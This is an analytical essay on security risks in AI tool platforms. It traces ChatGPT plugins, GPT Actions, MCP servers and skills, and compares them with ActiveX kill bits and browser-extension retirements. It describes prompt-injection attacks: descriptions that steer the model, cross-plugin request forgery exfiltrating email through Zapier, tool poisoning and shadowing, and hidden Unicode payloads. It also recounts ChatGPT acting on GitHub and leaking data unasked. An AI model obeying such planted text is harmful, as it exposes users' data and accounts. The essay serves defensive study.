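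Before the launch, OpenAI's testers found that plugins without safeguards could carry out sophisticated prompt injection, send fraudulent emails, bypass safety restrictions and misuse the information they received. OpenAI therefore reviewed plugins before listing them, required encrypted connections and limited each plugin to its own web domain. It also required suppliers to get the user's confirmation before changing their data, and said it would remove plugins that changed after approval.

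### How Iqbal and colleagues examined the plugin store

Iqbal and colleagues wanted to give designers of such platforms a list of the attacks each party could carry out against the others. They started with known attacks on older platforms and kept those that a plugin, a user or ChatGPT itself could carry out. They then added attacks that become possible when plugins are defined in ordinary language.

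They checked this list against the 268 plugins in OpenAI's store on 6 June 2023 and a few later ones. (By 1 August the store had 799.) They downloaded every manifest, used a program to fetch the interface specifications, and read both by hand, noting what each plugin did, what data it collected and whether users had to link an account. If a plugin looked capable of a listed attack, they installed it in ChatGPT and tried it. They revised the list whenever they found a new possible attack or a listed one proved infeasible.

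The published version by Iqbal and colleagues counts the plugins that showed each capability. These are the main results:

| Parties | Attacker's goal | Plugins with the capability |
|---|---|---|
| Plugins and users | Manipulate the user | 37 |
| Plugins and users | Collect the user's data | 35 |
| Plugins and users | Take over the user's account with another service | 27 |
| Plugins and users | Take over the user's machine | 2 |
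| Plugins and ChatGPT | Take over the model's session | 6 |
| Plugins and other plugins | Capture all requests on a topic | 14 |
| Plugins and other plugins | Capture requests meant for another plugin | 12 |
| Plugins and other plugins | Influence requests to another plugin | 2 |

The full list also covers attacks by users, who could flood a plugin's server with requests, and by ChatGPT's operator, who could copy a plugin's data.

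The table counts opportunities for harm, not attacks. A plugin that manages a user's code on GitHub needs access to their account, and a dishonest or hacked supplier could abuse that access. Many plugins therefore appear in the table because of access they needed to do their job. The counts may overlap, so their sum may exceed the number of risky plugins.

### Descriptions that changed what ChatGPT did

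AMZPRO was a plugin that helped people write product listings for Amazon. Its supplier used the plugin's description to instruct ChatGPT to always reply in English. ChatGPT normally answers in the language of the question, but with AMZPRO enabled it answered in English for the rest of the session, even though the user never used the plugin. This was only a nuisance, but a supplier could have used the same field to ask for private information or mislead the user.

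Expedia, one of OpenAI's launch partners, wrote in its plugin's description that ChatGPT should "ALWAYS" use the plugin for "ANY" travel query. When Iqbal and colleagues enabled it alongside plugins from two competitors, Trip.com and Klook, and asked about travel, ChatGPT used Expedia's without asking which one they preferred.

The AMZPRO result is better evidence than the Expedia result that a description caused the behaviour, because Iqbal and colleagues could compare it with an ordinary ChatGPT session. They reported no test of Expedia with the sentence removed, so ChatGPT might have chosen Expedia anyway, perhaps because it is well known.

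Even when a user named a shop, ChatGPT did not always use that shop's plugin. Tira, a beauty shop, had its own plugin, and Jio, a plugin from a separate company, also sold Tira's products. When a user enabled both and asked to shop from Tira, ChatGPT sent the request to Jio.

Suppliers had less success when they tried to use descriptions to protect people. Magic, a plugin that could arrange travel, came with an instruction that ChatGPT need not ask for personal information such as a name or email address. When the researchers gave ChatGPT a name, an email address, a date of birth and some health details, and then asked it to arrange a trip, it sent all of these to Magic. The instruction covered only what ChatGPT should ask for, not what the user had already supplied. A precise program would have had a rule for both cases, or the supplier could have found the gap by testing.

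Because all plugins shared one conversation, a plugin could also receive information the user had meant for another. In the researchers' test, ChatGPT sent a conversation containing login details for a server to PDF Exporter, a plugin that turned conversations into PDF files. The plugin's privacy policy stated that it did not collect, store or share personal information.

### What the study could not establish

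Iqbal and colleagues could rarely tell why a supplier had written something. They warn that the risks they found might come from bugs, careless practice or the limits of OpenAI's design. One plugin, Upskillr, appeared in the store twice, with identical files but on different suppliers' servers. The second copy might have been meant to collect data from people who thought they were using the original. Its server did not respond when the researchers tried it, and they could not verify any malicious intent.

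The researchers could see what data each plugin requested, but not what its supplier did with the data afterwards. They decided against submitting a malicious plugin to test OpenAI's review because real users might have installed it. They cited an account that a single person at OpenAI reviewed all the plugins.

OpenAI told the researchers that the issues did not pose a security risk to the platform, but the researchers disagreed. One plugin's supplier told them that it had reported a problem only OpenAI could fix, and that OpenAI had not fixed it.

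### When one plugin's text triggered another

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, studied the text that plugins returned rather than their descriptions. He asked ChatGPT to read a web page through one plugin, and text on the page caused ChatGPT to start a flight search through Expedia's plugin. *ChatGPT Plugins Open Security Holes From PDFs, Websites and More*, published by Tom's Hardware, reports that a journalist got the same result by adding a request for flights to a copy of an article. ChatGPT summarised the article correctly and then looked for flights to Hawaii.

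An unwanted flight search does little harm, so Rehberger looked for a plugin with more access. Zapier's plugin could read a user's email once the user had linked their account. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained* describes how a malicious page led ChatGPT to fetch the latest email through Zapier, summarise it and send the summary out in a web address. Willison (2023), who linked to the demonstration on 19 May, called it the first working example he had seen of prompt injection stealing private data through ChatGPT plugins. Both plugins worked as intended, as did the non-malicious tools in the later Notion and Salesforce cases.

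Rehberger named the attack *cross-plugin request forgery*, after an older attack in which a web page makes a visitor's browser send unwanted requests to another site. The older attack is mainly dangerous when the request changes something, such as a router's settings. With plugins, requests that only read data were dangerous too, because ChatGPT could pass on what it had read in several ways.

Zapier responded by making users confirm actions while logged in to its own site. A confirmation link in the chat would not have been enough, because hostile text could have led ChatGPT to open the link itself. The extra step made the plugin slower to use. Saif, a plugin developer, wrote in *How to avoid Cross Plugin Request Forgery* that sending people to another website to approve each request worsened the experience, and asked whether anyone had found a middle ground.

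### OpenAI's confirmations

In June 2023 OpenAI acknowledged that text returned by a tool could contain instructions for the model to do things the user had not intended. It called this an open research question and, in the meantime, advised developers to use only trusted tools and to ask the user before sending an email, posting online or buying something.

OpenAI also said it would reject plugins that acted without the user's confirmation, but at first it did not seem to enforce the rule. In Embrace The Red's *Plugin Vulnerabilities*, Rehberger counted 445 approved plugins, of which 51 used OAuth, a system that lets a service act in a user's account without having the password. He tried a few of these and found more that an attacker could misuse through hostile text. One of them, Chat With Code, had access to users' GitHub accounts, and a web page could make it turn all of a user's private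 code public. Rehberger says he contacted OpenAI at least four times over several months, with little response.

OpenAI reacted more quickly to an accident. A Reddit user with the Chat With Code plugin enabled reported that ChatGPT had posted an issue on GitHub without being asked. According to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Removes the "Chat with Code" Plugin From Store*, the report reached the front page of the discussion site Hacker News, and OpenAI removed the plugin a few hours later because it did not ask for confirmation. Other vulnerable plugins stayed in the store.

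GPT Actions, which replaced plugins, moved the confirmation into ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Production notes on GPT Actions*, a supplier can mark each request as consequential or not. ChatGPT always asks the user to confirm a consequential request, such as paying for a hotel room. For other requests, it offers an "always allow" button. If the supplier has not marked a request, ChatGPT treats it as consequential unless it only fetches data.

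The supplier rates the danger of its own component, as the author of an ActiveX control did, although Internet Explorer had no prompt that a supplier could switch on but not off. By default, ChatGPT treats unmarked requests cautiously if they make changes, but not if they only read. Rehberger's email theft involved only reading an email and opening a web address. OpenAI now lets users choose whether to approve every action, approve only changes, or let ChatGPT approve low-risk actions itself. Approving only changes leaves the same weakness, unless ChatGPT also checks the addresses it opens.

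### What a control or an extension could not do with a description

Many of the problems that Iqbal and colleagues found would have been familiar to anyone who had run an extension store. OpenAI could have borrowed existing solutions for duplicate listings and suppliers that ask for too much data. A system whose behavior was partly determined by plain language was less familiar.

ChatGPT's model used a plugin's description to decide what to do, so a sentence in that description could act as both documentation and an instruction. The publisher's name in an ActiveX dialog had no effect on how Internet Explorer worked, and an extension's store description doesn't change how Chrome behaves. A false description can mislead a person into installing an extension, but the browser still runs only the code and enforces only the declared permissions.

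A signature would have shown that AMZPRO's description came from AMZPRO and had not changed, but ChatGPT would still have answered in English. Requiring permissions would not have prevented this either, because the plugin used no special power. Permissions do limit the damage that hostile text can do, since it cannot lead a model to send email if no tool in the session can. But if the user has enabled an email plugin for good reasons, permission to send email does not restrict whose words may prompt the model to use it.

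ChatGPT's plugins ran on separate servers, which isolated their code from one another even more than Chrome isolates its extensions, but text from all of them entered the same conversation. The model had no reliable way to keep one supplier's text from affecting how it used other suppliers' plugins.

### Tool poisoning in MCP

MCP kept the plugin practice of giving the model tool descriptions written by third parties. The model needs a tool's description to identify what the tool is for, so a host cannot simply ignore the description as it can a "read-only" hint from a server it does not trust.

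On 1 April 2025 the security firm Invariant Labs warned of *tool poisoning*, in which somebody hides instructions to the model in a tool's description. For example, the supplier of a tool that adds two numbers could use its description to ask the model to include the contents of a private file with every sum. The tool's code could be flawless, and the user would see only a calculator. The firm's *MCP Security Notification* (2025) listed Anthropic, OpenAI, the automation service Zapier and the code editor Cursor among those susceptible.

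As with AMZPRO, the poisoned tool's description can take effect as soon as the host loads it, even if the model never calls the tool, and it can change how the model uses tools from other sources. Willison drew attention that month to *tool shadowing*, in which a malicious server intercepts or overrides calls to a trusted one connected to the same agent. Users can't detect this attack by checking the trusted server's code.

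*MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, counts among them descriptions that present a tool as preferred or more secure than the alternatives. By that standard, Expedia's 2023 description was a mild case of tool poisoning, although Expedia published it under its own name and presumably wanted to attract customers rather than steal secrets. The term therefore covers everything from pushy marketing to theft. A scanner that only looked for commands in descriptions would flag many honest ones, such as the recipe plugin's, which includes a command about grams.

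Skills are even harder to review. A reviewer can question why a calculator's description contains an instruction, but a skill is supposed to consist of instructions. The reviewer has to judge whether each one serves the skill's purpose, and AIR's brand-landingpage showed that every instruction can be sensible on its own. According to OpenAI's *Plugins*, the company's current plugins can contain both MCP servers and skills, so one download may bring in both tool descriptions and skill instructions.

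### How often models obey poisoned descriptions

MCPTox, a benchmark for tool poisoning, contains 1,348 malicious cases built on 45 real MCP servers and 353 real tools. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) reports that the 20 agent set-ups tested on the benchmark generally failed, and that more capable models were often easier to exploit, probably because models that follow instructions better also follow an attacker's instructions better.

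Some developers therefore train models to distinguish the user's instructions from commands in other text. The best evidence that this helps comes from the Trajectory Labs test, in which prompt injection almost never succeeded against the latest Claude models, even without the auto mode classifier. It succeeded far more often against GPT-5.6 Sol, another advanced model from the same period. Neither result is specific to tool descriptions.

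The evidence on descriptions is more mixed. *Subverting Tool Arguments* (2026) tested two versions of SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection. The paper's baseline attacks succeeded in at most 4 per cent of 75 cases taken from MCPTox. On another benchmark, in which the descriptions used a persuasive story, the highest success rate was 39 per cent for the smaller version and 28 per cent for the larger. That benchmark has only 18 cases, so 39 per cent is seven successes, but the result still suggests that a low success rate on one set of attacks does not carry over to others.

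Better training clearly can reduce the problem, and MCPTox does not contradict this, because general capability is different from training against injection. But the lowest figures come from fixed sets of scenarios, and a real attacker can keep rewriting a description until it works. Training may also help least with steering like Expedia's. A model can learn that a calculator doesn't need private files, but a description that asks it to use a travel plugin for travel looks normal.

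### Showing people the description

One remedy is to show users everything the model reads. On his own site, lbeurerkellner (2025), who worked on the Invariant report, argued that tool descriptions deserve the same scrutiny as untrusted code, and that hiding them from users lets attackers use them unnoticed.

Showing users the text that plugins give the model would expose a crude attack to anyone who read it. But each ChatGPT plugin could supply up to 8,000 characters, so a user with three plugins could have faced 24,000 characters, or several pages, before asking the first question. Few people would read that much, since they often skip much shorter prompts. Showing the text would help reviewers and company administrators more than ordinary users.

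A host also has to show the user the same text it gives the model. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) examines a class of characters that people cannot see but a model can still read. A person could read the whole description in the approval window and still approve text they cannot see. Hosts can fix this fairly easily by removing such characters or making them visible.

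Software can do some of the reading instead. Ten days after its warning, Invariant Labs released a scanner. *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025) presents it as protection against poisoned descriptions and descriptions that change after approval. The firm was offering a product for a problem it had just publicised, though that does not make the problem less real. Scanners for skills on ClawHub rarely flagged the same skills as suspicious, and scanners for descriptions face the same difficulty.

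*Weighing the Envelope* also describes TRUSTDESC, a proposal to ignore the supplier's description and generate a new one from the tool's code. This prevents the supplier from inserting commands to the model in the description itself. Because it requires the code, it suits local servers but not remote ones, and it cannot work for a skill that contains only instructions.

### Keeping components apart

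Iqbal and colleagues recommended running each plugin in its own sandbox, with a defined protocol for exchanging information, much as browsers isolate websites from one another. AMZPRO's instruction about English would then have stayed in AMZPRO's sandbox, and PDF Exporter would not have received login details meant for another service.

The three researchers and two colleagues later built a prototype, SecGPT (2024). It runs each app in an isolated environment with its own language model, and a trusted central component passes the user's requests to the right app. If one app needs something from another, the message must go through a controlled channel, and the user can refuse it. In the group's case studies, SecGPT prevented many of the problems that arise when apps share a conversation. It added less than 30 per cent to the running time of three-quarters of the test queries.

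That is a modest drawback given the protection, but isolation leaves two gaps. The system still has to choose which app receives a request, and if it chooses by reading descriptions, a supplier can write one that attracts every travel query. An email app that reads a hostile message is also still exposed, because its sandbox contains both the message and the ability to send email.

### Limiting what may follow untrusted text

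Rehberger proposed that, by default, one plugin should not be able to invoke another, especially for high-stakes actions. When one does need to invoke another, the user should see which plugin ChatGPT is about to call and what data it will send. This does not require the model to recognise hostile text. ChatGPT would have asked the user before running the flight search, whatever the web page contained.

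OpenAI has since turned much of this into rules for suppliers. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* would now forbid or restrict most of what researchers found in 2023:

| Found in 2023 | OpenAI's present rule |
|---|---|
| Expedia's "ALWAYS" for "ANY" travel query | Descriptions may not favour one plugin over others or recommend overly broad use |
| AMZPRO's language rule for the whole session | Plugins may act only within the task the user authorised |
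| PDF Exporter's copy of the conversation | Tools may not request the full conversation history |
| Upskillr's duplicate | No copycat plugins, and suppliers must verify their identity |
| Chat With Code's unconfirmed changes | Suppliers must label tools that make changes, and labels do not replace confirmation for irreversible ones |

A supplier also may not instruct the model to call another plugin to finish a task. Because the rules are detailed, a reviewer can check a description against them more easily than against a general ban on prompt injection. But they apply only to plugins in OpenAI's directory, and they cover what suppliers write, not the content of web pages or emails that a plugin returns. OpenAI's 2023 rule on confirmation was also clear, but Chat With Code stayed in the store until the accident on GitHub.

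A technical limit in the host would cover text from any source, but it would also interrupt tasks that people want an agent to complete on its own. In 2023, OpenAI encouraged plugins to work together, so that a user could ask for a flight and a hotel in one sentence. The hotel plugin needs the dates that the flight plugin returned, and if the host asked for approval at every such step, users would soon click yes out of habit. The host could ask less often if it let dates and prices pass in a fixed format and stopped only when free text from outside precedes an action that sends data out or changes something.

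## How bad components were switched off and old platforms retired

Confirmations and isolation limit the harm a bad component can do, but they leave it in place. If a component proves dangerous after people have installed it, somebody has to switch it off on their machines. Sometimes the host's maker retires the whole system for loading components.

### The kill bit

Internet Explorer blocked individual controls with a *kill bit*. Microsoft's *The Kill-Bit FAQ* (2008) explains that this is an entry in the Windows registry under the control's class ID. If the entry contains the value 0x400, Internet Explorer will not load the control, regardless of who signed it or whether it is marked as safe. Office checks for kill bits on controls inside documents, and any other program that displays pages with Internet Explorer's engine checks for them by default.

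An administrator could set a kill bit on a single computer. Microsoft distributed kill bits to everyone else in security updates through Windows Update.

A kill bit stopped a control from loading in the browser, even if the user downloaded and installed it again. The control stayed on the disk, and other programs could still use it. Signatures had left a gap, because the old version of a control remained validly signed after its publisher fixed it. The kill bit closed this gap by stopping web pages from exploiting the old version.

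The fixed control then needed a new class ID, but existing web pages still requested the old one. The second part of Microsoft's *The Kill-Bit FAQ* describes the solution, another registry value, nicknamed the "Phoenix bit", that holds the replacement's class ID. Suppose a bank blocks its control A and releases a fixed control B. When a page requests A, Internet Explorer finds the kill bit, reads the alternate class ID and loads B, so the bank does not have to edit its pages.

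By 2008 Microsoft was also blocking other companies' controls, but only if those companies agreed. The Register's *Microsoft ramps up vuln ActiveX controls cull* (2008) reported three rounds of blocking between April and August, covering software from Yahoo, BackWeb, HP and Aurigma. All four had released patches months earlier, so the kill bits were for people who had not installed the patches. Seltzer (*Microsoft Will Kill ActiveX Controls*, 2008) thought Windows Update was the only practical way to reach those people, because few old controls could update themselves and users were unlikely to check for updates. He also wanted Microsoft to update other companies' software, though he accepted that cost and liability were serious obstacles.

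Microsoft had asked for consent in earlier cases too. In December 2005, it set the kill bit, with the owner's permission, for a control that customers had used to uninstall the copy protection on Sony BMG's music CDs (Microsoft, 2005). Older versions of the uninstaller had a security flaw. The consent rule made sense for a company that also competed with many of these developers. However, a developer who ignored the problem or had gone out of business could leave users with a dangerous control.

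### Where kill bits failed

Blocking a whole control could also break legitimate software. In August 2008 Microsoft planned to block a control that web pages could use to obtain personal information, such as email addresses. Testing showed that a kill bit would partly break Remote Assistance, the Windows feature for helping someone with their computer remotely, so Microsoft restricted the control to specific applications instead. Kill bits also broke some companies' own software. Microsoft's *VB6 and security in the Kill-Bit world* advised developers at those companies to install newer controls that would handle requests for the old ones.

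A kill bit could also fail to block a flaw, because controls often share code that sits in a separate file. In an example from the last part of Microsoft's *The Kill-Bit FAQ*, a developer fixes a flaw in such a file, sets the kill bit for the old control and releases a new one. If an attacker then gets the old file back onto the machine, the new control may load it and bring back the flaw. The kill bit doesn't prevent this because it applies only to the old control's class ID. Microsoft advised developers to make the new control check the file's version before using it.

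In two cases, a web page could get around the kill bit check. Will Dormann, later a co-author of the Dranzer study, found one of them, in which a specially written page could make Internet Explorer skip the check. CERT Coordination Center's *Microsoft Internet Explorer does not honor ActiveX kill bit* (2006) warned that such a page could then use any control disabled only by a kill bit, including some that let an attacker run code or change files.

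Microsoft learned of the flaw on 27 June 2005 and fixed it on 13 December in update MS05-054. The bulletin described the fix only as "defense-in-depth improvements" to the kill-bit mechanism, and CERT explained the flaw publicly six weeks later. The vague description did less harm than it might have, because Microsoft rated the update critical for other reasons and told customers to install it immediately.

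The second flaw, which was harder to repair, was in the Active Template Library, ready-made Microsoft code that many developers had built into their controls. A page could give an affected control stored data that named a blocked control, and the affected control would then start the blocked one without Internet Explorer's usual check. According to The Register's *Microsoft emergency fix kills bugs in IE, Visual Studio* (2009), this brought back vulnerabilities that Microsoft had dealt with long before.

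Microsoft issued two emergency updates on 28 July 2009. One corrected the library, and the other changed Internet Explorer to help prevent all attacks known at the time, according to Microsoft's advisory. Correcting the library did not repair controls that already contained the faulty code, so their developers had to rebuild them. Microsoft did not know how many applications were affected but believed the vast majority were safe.

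### Switching off extensions and skills

Every Chrome extension has an ID, much as every ActiveX control had a class ID, and if Google identifies an extension as malware, Chrome can disable it without the developer's consent. If Google removes an extension from its store for a lesser violation, or the developer withdraws it, Chrome only suggests that the user uninstall it, so people can keep using an extension that nobody maintains.

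Google's removals also apply only to Chrome, so some malicious extensions stayed available for Edge long after the Chrome versions were gone. Microsoft's kill bits covered more programs because many Windows applications used Internet Explorer's engine.

A company can instead allow only components on an approved list. Internet Explorer had Administrator Approved Controls for this, and administrators can set similar lists for extensions in Chrome and MCP servers in Claude Code. An allow-list also stops bad components that nobody has reported yet, but someone has to review each request to add a component. Home users rarely have anyone to do that.

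Removing a skill from a registry stops new installations but leaves the copies already on users' machines. After Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills in the skills.sh campaign, people who had installed them still had to delete them by hand, according to TechRadar. To do that, they had to hear about the campaign and recognise the skills. ActiveX kill bits, by contrast, reached users through Windows updates.

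### How ActiveX left the browser

Microsoft spent years making ActiveX less dangerous before dropping it. Internet Explorer 7 turned off many installed controls by default. On Windows Vista, it also added Protected Mode, which ran the browser and its controls with fewer permissions than the user had. An attacker who took over a control could still read most of the user's files but normally could not change them. Windows XP, which most people still used, did not have Protected Mode.

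Internet Explorer 11 turned on Enhanced Protected Mode, a stricter version of Protected Mode, by default, according to Microsoft's *IE compatibility changes by version*. Many older ActiveX controls could not run in it. As with the early Firefox extensions, it was difficult to remove powers that developers had relied on.

Attackers also exploited outdated controls. Microsoft's *Internet Explorer begins blocking out-of-date ActiveX controls* (2014) reported that each month in 2013, Java accounted for 84.6 to 98.5 per cent of detections related to exploit kits, which are ready-made packages for attacking visitors' browsers. Many of these attacks used flaws that newer versions of Java had fixed. Internet Explorer therefore began downloading a list of outdated controls from Microsoft and warning users when a page tried to load one. The user could update the control or click "Run this time".

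Internet Explorer's list of outdated ActiveX controls could block an old version of Java while allowing a new one, so the new version did not need another class ID. Microsoft made concessions to companies by exempting internal and trusted sites and, after customers objected, delaying the first blocking by about a month, to 9 September 2014. It also promised in *Blocked out-of-date ActiveX controls* that companies would usually get a month's notice of additions. It later added old versions of Silverlight, its own multimedia plug-in, to the list. SiliconANGLE's *Internet Explorer cracks down on outdated ActiveX controls* (2014) noted that Chrome and Firefox had blocked unsafe and outdated plug-ins for some time.

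Microsoft launched a new browser, Edge, in 2015 without support for ActiveX. Microsoft's *A break from the past, part 2* (2015) lists the expected benefits as simpler code and better performance, security, reliability and compatibility with other browsers. It explains that HTML5, the newer standard for web pages, had greatly reduced the need for ActiveX controls, and that Edge would display PDF and Flash content itself. People who still needed ActiveX could use Internet Explorer, which Microsoft kept in Windows 10.

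Microsoft (2021) reported in its advice on leaving Internet Explorer that enterprises had an average of 1,678 legacy applications each. A few very large companies can raise the average considerably, and not every legacy application uses ActiveX, but the figure helps explain why Microsoft could not simply switch the browser off.

Microsoft ended support for Internet Explorer on most editions of Windows 10 on 15 June 2022, almost 26 years after version 3.0 introduced ActiveX. *Internet Explorer 11 has retired and is officially out of support* (Microsoft, 2022) exempted Windows Server and some editions for critical systems. Everyone else can use IE mode in Edge, which displays old sites with the old engine and can still run ActiveX controls. Microsoft has promised to support IE mode until at least 2029, and its document *Internet Explorer 11* says customers will get a year's notice before it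 ends.

Attackers have already exploited the old engine that Microsoft kept. To ease the transition, Microsoft had given Edge a button that reloaded a page in IE mode. In August 2025 it learned that attackers were luring people to fake but official-looking sites and asking them to reload the page in IE mode (The Hacker News, 2025). The attackers used a flaw in the old JavaScript engine to run their code and a second flaw to escape the browser, according to BetaNews' *Microsoft restrains IE Mode access in Edge because of abuse*.

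The old engine was still there partly because companies depended on ActiveX controls, although the attack did not need one. Microsoft's *Securing the Future* explains that the company responded by removing the IE mode button and similar shortcuts for ordinary users, who now have to allow IE mode for each site in Edge's settings.

Office kept ActiveX on by default for longer, with a prompt before controls could run. Microsoft began blocking controls by default in Office 2024 in October 2024, according to University of Toronto's *ActiveX will be disabled by default in Microsoft Office Apps* (2024), and began doing the same in Microsoft 365 in April 2025. Patel explains in *ActiveX disabled by default in Microsoft 365* (2025) that attackers could persuade people to enable dangerous controls. Some controls in existing documents now appear only as still images, although users can restore the prompt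 unless an administrator controls the setting.

### South Korea's dependence

South Korea shows how hard it can be to leave a platform once public services depend on it. Its Digital Signature Act of 1999 created a national system of *public certificates*, files that people used to prove their identity to banks and government offices. At the time, the United States restricted exports of strong encryption, so South Korea developed its own cipher, which browsers did not support. Banks and government sites supplied the missing software as ActiveX controls, and later added other controls, such as personal firewalls.

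The choice was reasonable in 1999, but it tied the country to one browser. By the early 2010s, Microsoft products had almost 99 per cent of the market. Mac users relied on office computers, internet cafes or a second copy of Windows to shop online, according to a 2013 Washington Post article cited by How-To Geek. Each new security control brought another prompt, and people learned to click "yes" automatically. They also often kept their certificates on an ordinary hard disk or flash drive, where malicious software could copy them.

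The South Korean government eventually promised to clear ActiveX from its sites by 2020. The Nation's *Can Korea successfully ditch ActiveX once and for all?* cast doubt on whether this would solve the problem, because the government planned to substitute ordinary Windows programs where it could not simply remove ActiveX. Like ActiveX controls, these programs have to run on the user's computer with wide powers, and they do not work on a Mac or a phone.

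Asia Economy's *'Plugin' Completely Disappears from Public Websites* later reported that the campaign had removed 99.9 per cent of plug-ins from public sites and 89.7 per cent from private ones between 2018 and 2020. These figures somewhat overstate the removal, because the guidelines allowed sites to keep security programs that web standards could not replace, as long as they were optional.

The law also had to change. In May 2020 the National Assembly voted to abolish the public certificate system, with 171 of the 173 members present in favour (Lim, *Abolition of Public Certification... Electronic Signature Act Amendment Passed by National Assembly*). The certificates lost their special status on 10 December 2020 (Bu, *Goodbye Gongin Injeungseo"… Amendment to Electronic Signature Act Enforcement Decree Passed*), after the system had lasted 21 years. Other browsers had acquired strong encryption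 long before then, so the delay had more to do with law and habit than with technology.

Microsoft's 2022 announcement of Internet Explorer's retirement linked to translations in only two languages, Japanese and Korean, which suggests the company knew that users in Japan and Korea would be most affected.

### Firefox's old extensions and Manifest V2

Mozilla announced in August 2015 that it would replace Firefox's old extension system, in which every extension could do anything the user could. Firefox 57 stopped running the old extensions on 14 November 2017. The new system, WebExtensions, closely resembles Chrome's, and its extensions list their permissions in a manifest.

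Mozilla dropped the old design partly for security, but also because it made Firefox hard to change. Extensions could alter almost any part of the browser, so almost any change to Firefox could break them. Mozilla wanted to split Firefox into several processes to make it faster and more stable, but many old extensions were incompatible with this. It also hoped to review extensions more quickly and make it easier for developers to support several browsers.

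Some extensions could not do the same work under the new system. The download manager DownThemAll, for example, returned only in 2019, rewritten and with fewer features. Users who needed old extensions could stay on an extended-support version of Firefox until September 2018.

Google took almost eight years to retire Manifest V2, Chrome's older extension format, although its replacement, Manifest V3, was less of a change. Google postponed the deadlines more than once, partly because Manifest V3 still lacked functions that developers needed. Companies could keep V2 extensions running on their staff's computers until mid-2025, several months after Google began disabling them for ordinary users.

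### The end of ChatGPT plugins

OpenAI ended plugins far more abruptly. On 19 March 2024 it stopped users from starting new conversations with plugins, and existing conversations stopped working on 9 April, little more than a year after OpenAI introduced plugins.

OpenAI had already introduced the replacement, GPTs, in November 2023. These were versions of ChatGPT that anyone could customise with instructions and files. A GPT could also have *actions*, which called outside services much as plugins had. OpenAI said that GPTs could do everything plugins could and included improvements that users and developers had asked for. Suppliers could reuse their servers and interface specifications, but had to build a GPT around them.

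Weak demand is a better explanation for OpenAI retiring plugins than prompt injection. OpenAI did not give prompt injection as a reason, although researchers had demonstrated it with plugins in May 2023. That same month, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly told a group of developers that plugins other than web browsing had not yet found a market. He suggested that many companies wanted ChatGPT inside their own apps, not their apps inside ChatGPT. GPTs were much more popular with creators, who had made over 3 million by January 2024, compared with about a thousand plugins. These figures overstate the difference, because making a GPT required no programming and most GPTs did not call an outside service.

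In October 2025 OpenAI tried again with apps in ChatGPT, this time built on MCP. It said that an open standard would let developers' apps run in other hosts. When it opened submissions that December, it reviewed each app and froze the tool names and descriptions at the reviewed version, so developers had to resubmit an app to change them. Developers can still change the code behind the tools, as with any remote server. OpenAI introduced its current plugins and their guidelines later.

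### How the retirements compare

| Platform | How long it took | Who decided | Replacement | Who bore most of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActiveX in the browser | From 2015 to at least 2029 | Microsoft, under pressure from customers | HTML5, with IE mode for old sites | Organisations with old applications |
| Old Firefox extensions | August 2015 to November 2017 | Mozilla | WebExtensions | Extension developers, and users who lost functions |
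| Manifest V2 | October 2018 to August 2026 | Google, for Chrome and its store | Manifest V3 | Developers and users of ad blockers |
| ChatGPT plugins | Three weeks in 2024 | OpenAI | GPTs with actions | Plugin suppliers |

The periods do not start from quite the same point. Microsoft did not announce in 2015 that ActiveX would end, and plugin suppliers could have guessed that plugins would be retired when GPTs appeared four months before the wind-down. Even so, the differences are large, and they do not match how dangerous each platform was. ActiveX controls had the greatest powers and took the longest to retire, whereas plugins could not run code on the user's machine.

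The number of people who depended on a platform explains much more. A company that had built its payroll system on ActiveX needed money and programmers to replace it, and until then it could press Microsoft for more time. Few businesses depended on ChatGPT plugins after a year. OpenAI's control over the host also helped, since all plugin calls went through ChatGPT and OpenAI didn't have to update anybody's computer.

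The decisions also had different motives. Experts had criticised the security of ActiveX since 1996, which gave Microsoft a reason to retire it, but Microsoft left it out of a browser only after HTML5 let web pages do most of the same work by themselves. The later change in Office was more clearly a security decision, because Microsoft blocked the controls without offering a replacement.

Security and speed were both reasons for Firefox's change, so it is hard to tell how much each mattered. Security only partly explains the retirement of Manifest V2, since V3 does little to stop deliberate spying, and critics suspected that Google's advertising interests played a part. The evidence suggests that OpenAI retired ChatGPT plugins because of product strategy and weak uptake. With the GPTs that replaced them, a model still called outside services, so most of the security problem remained.

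### Switching off agent tools

OpenAI could end plugins by itself because only ChatGPT loaded them. An MCP server or a skill may work in dozens of hosts. If Anthropic blocked a server in Claude, the same server would still work in ChatGPT or a code editor, and the maker of each host would have to decide separately whether to block it.

The official MCP Registry offers a partial solution. When its maintainers remove a server, they mark the entry as deleted but leave it visible to other programs, so marketplaces that copy the registry can remove the server too. A host could also use this status to disable installed copies, as Chrome does with malicious extensions. The registry itself cannot disable a server on a user's machine, and it does not cover servers that people install from elsewhere.

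A shared blocklist would need a reliable way to identify what to block. Internet Explorer could identify a control by its class ID, but a skill has only a name, which other people may use for a different skill. A host could block a file by its hash, as Internet Explorer could with signed downloads, but an attacker would only have to change one word to get a different hash. Blocking the publisher's account or repository is harder to evade, though it may also block the publisher's harmless skills.

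Remote servers are easier to stop. Their owner can turn them off for every host at once, and a host can block their web domain if the owner is at fault. Services such as GitHub can also cancel the access that users have granted to a malicious server, whichever host they use and even if the server remains in the host's settings.

Retiring an insecure part of the protocol is slower. MCP's maintainers can drop a feature from the specification, but hosts and servers can keep supporting older versions. In March 2025, for example, the maintainers replaced the original method of connecting to remote servers and explained how hosts could still support servers that used it. Each host's maker then has to decide when to stop supporting the old method, and the first to stop risks losing users whose tools no longer work.
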